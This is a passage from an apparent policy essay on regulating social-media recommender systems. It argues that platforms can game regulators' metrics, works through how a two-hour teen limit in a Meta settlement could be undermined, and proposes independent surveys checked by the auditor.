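Platforms hold most of the data that could settle whether their recommender systems harm users. Even people who doubt the harm therefore have reason to support compulsory measurement, since a company confident in its feed should expect the results to support it. Removing a feature by law requires more evidence, unless users would lose little without the feature. They would lose less without autoplay than without personalised ranking, because a person who wants the next video can still tap on it.

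### When the regulator's metric becomes the target

A company that faces a fine for missing a target will try to meet the target, so Goodhart's law applies to regulators' metrics as much as to clicks. TikTok could satisfy a rule on repetition by putting a cookery video between every two sad ones. If a regulator judged TikTok by how many people use its controls, the company could prompt more people to press buttons that barely change the feed.

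The two-hour limit in the Meta settlement has the same weakness. Suppose a teenager used to watch 60 videos an hour for three hours a day, and 5% of them were upsetting, or nine a day. With a two-hour limit, the number falls to six if the mix stays the same. But if Meta responds by giving engagement more weight in its ranking, and the upsetting share rises to 7.5%, the teenager again sees nine. The teenager could also spend some of the lost hour on direct messages, which the limit does not cover and where most of the unwanted sexual advances in Instagram's survey took place.

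A regulator can make this harder by checking outcomes that the company does not control. It could ask a random sample of teenagers about their past week, as the Neely Center does with adults, and keep some of the questions secret until the survey begins. The settlement's auditor is well suited to this, because the job includes judging both whether Meta has installed the safety features and whether they work. If the time limit holds but teenagers report no fewer upsetting experiences, the auditor will have evidence that it limits the wrong quantity.
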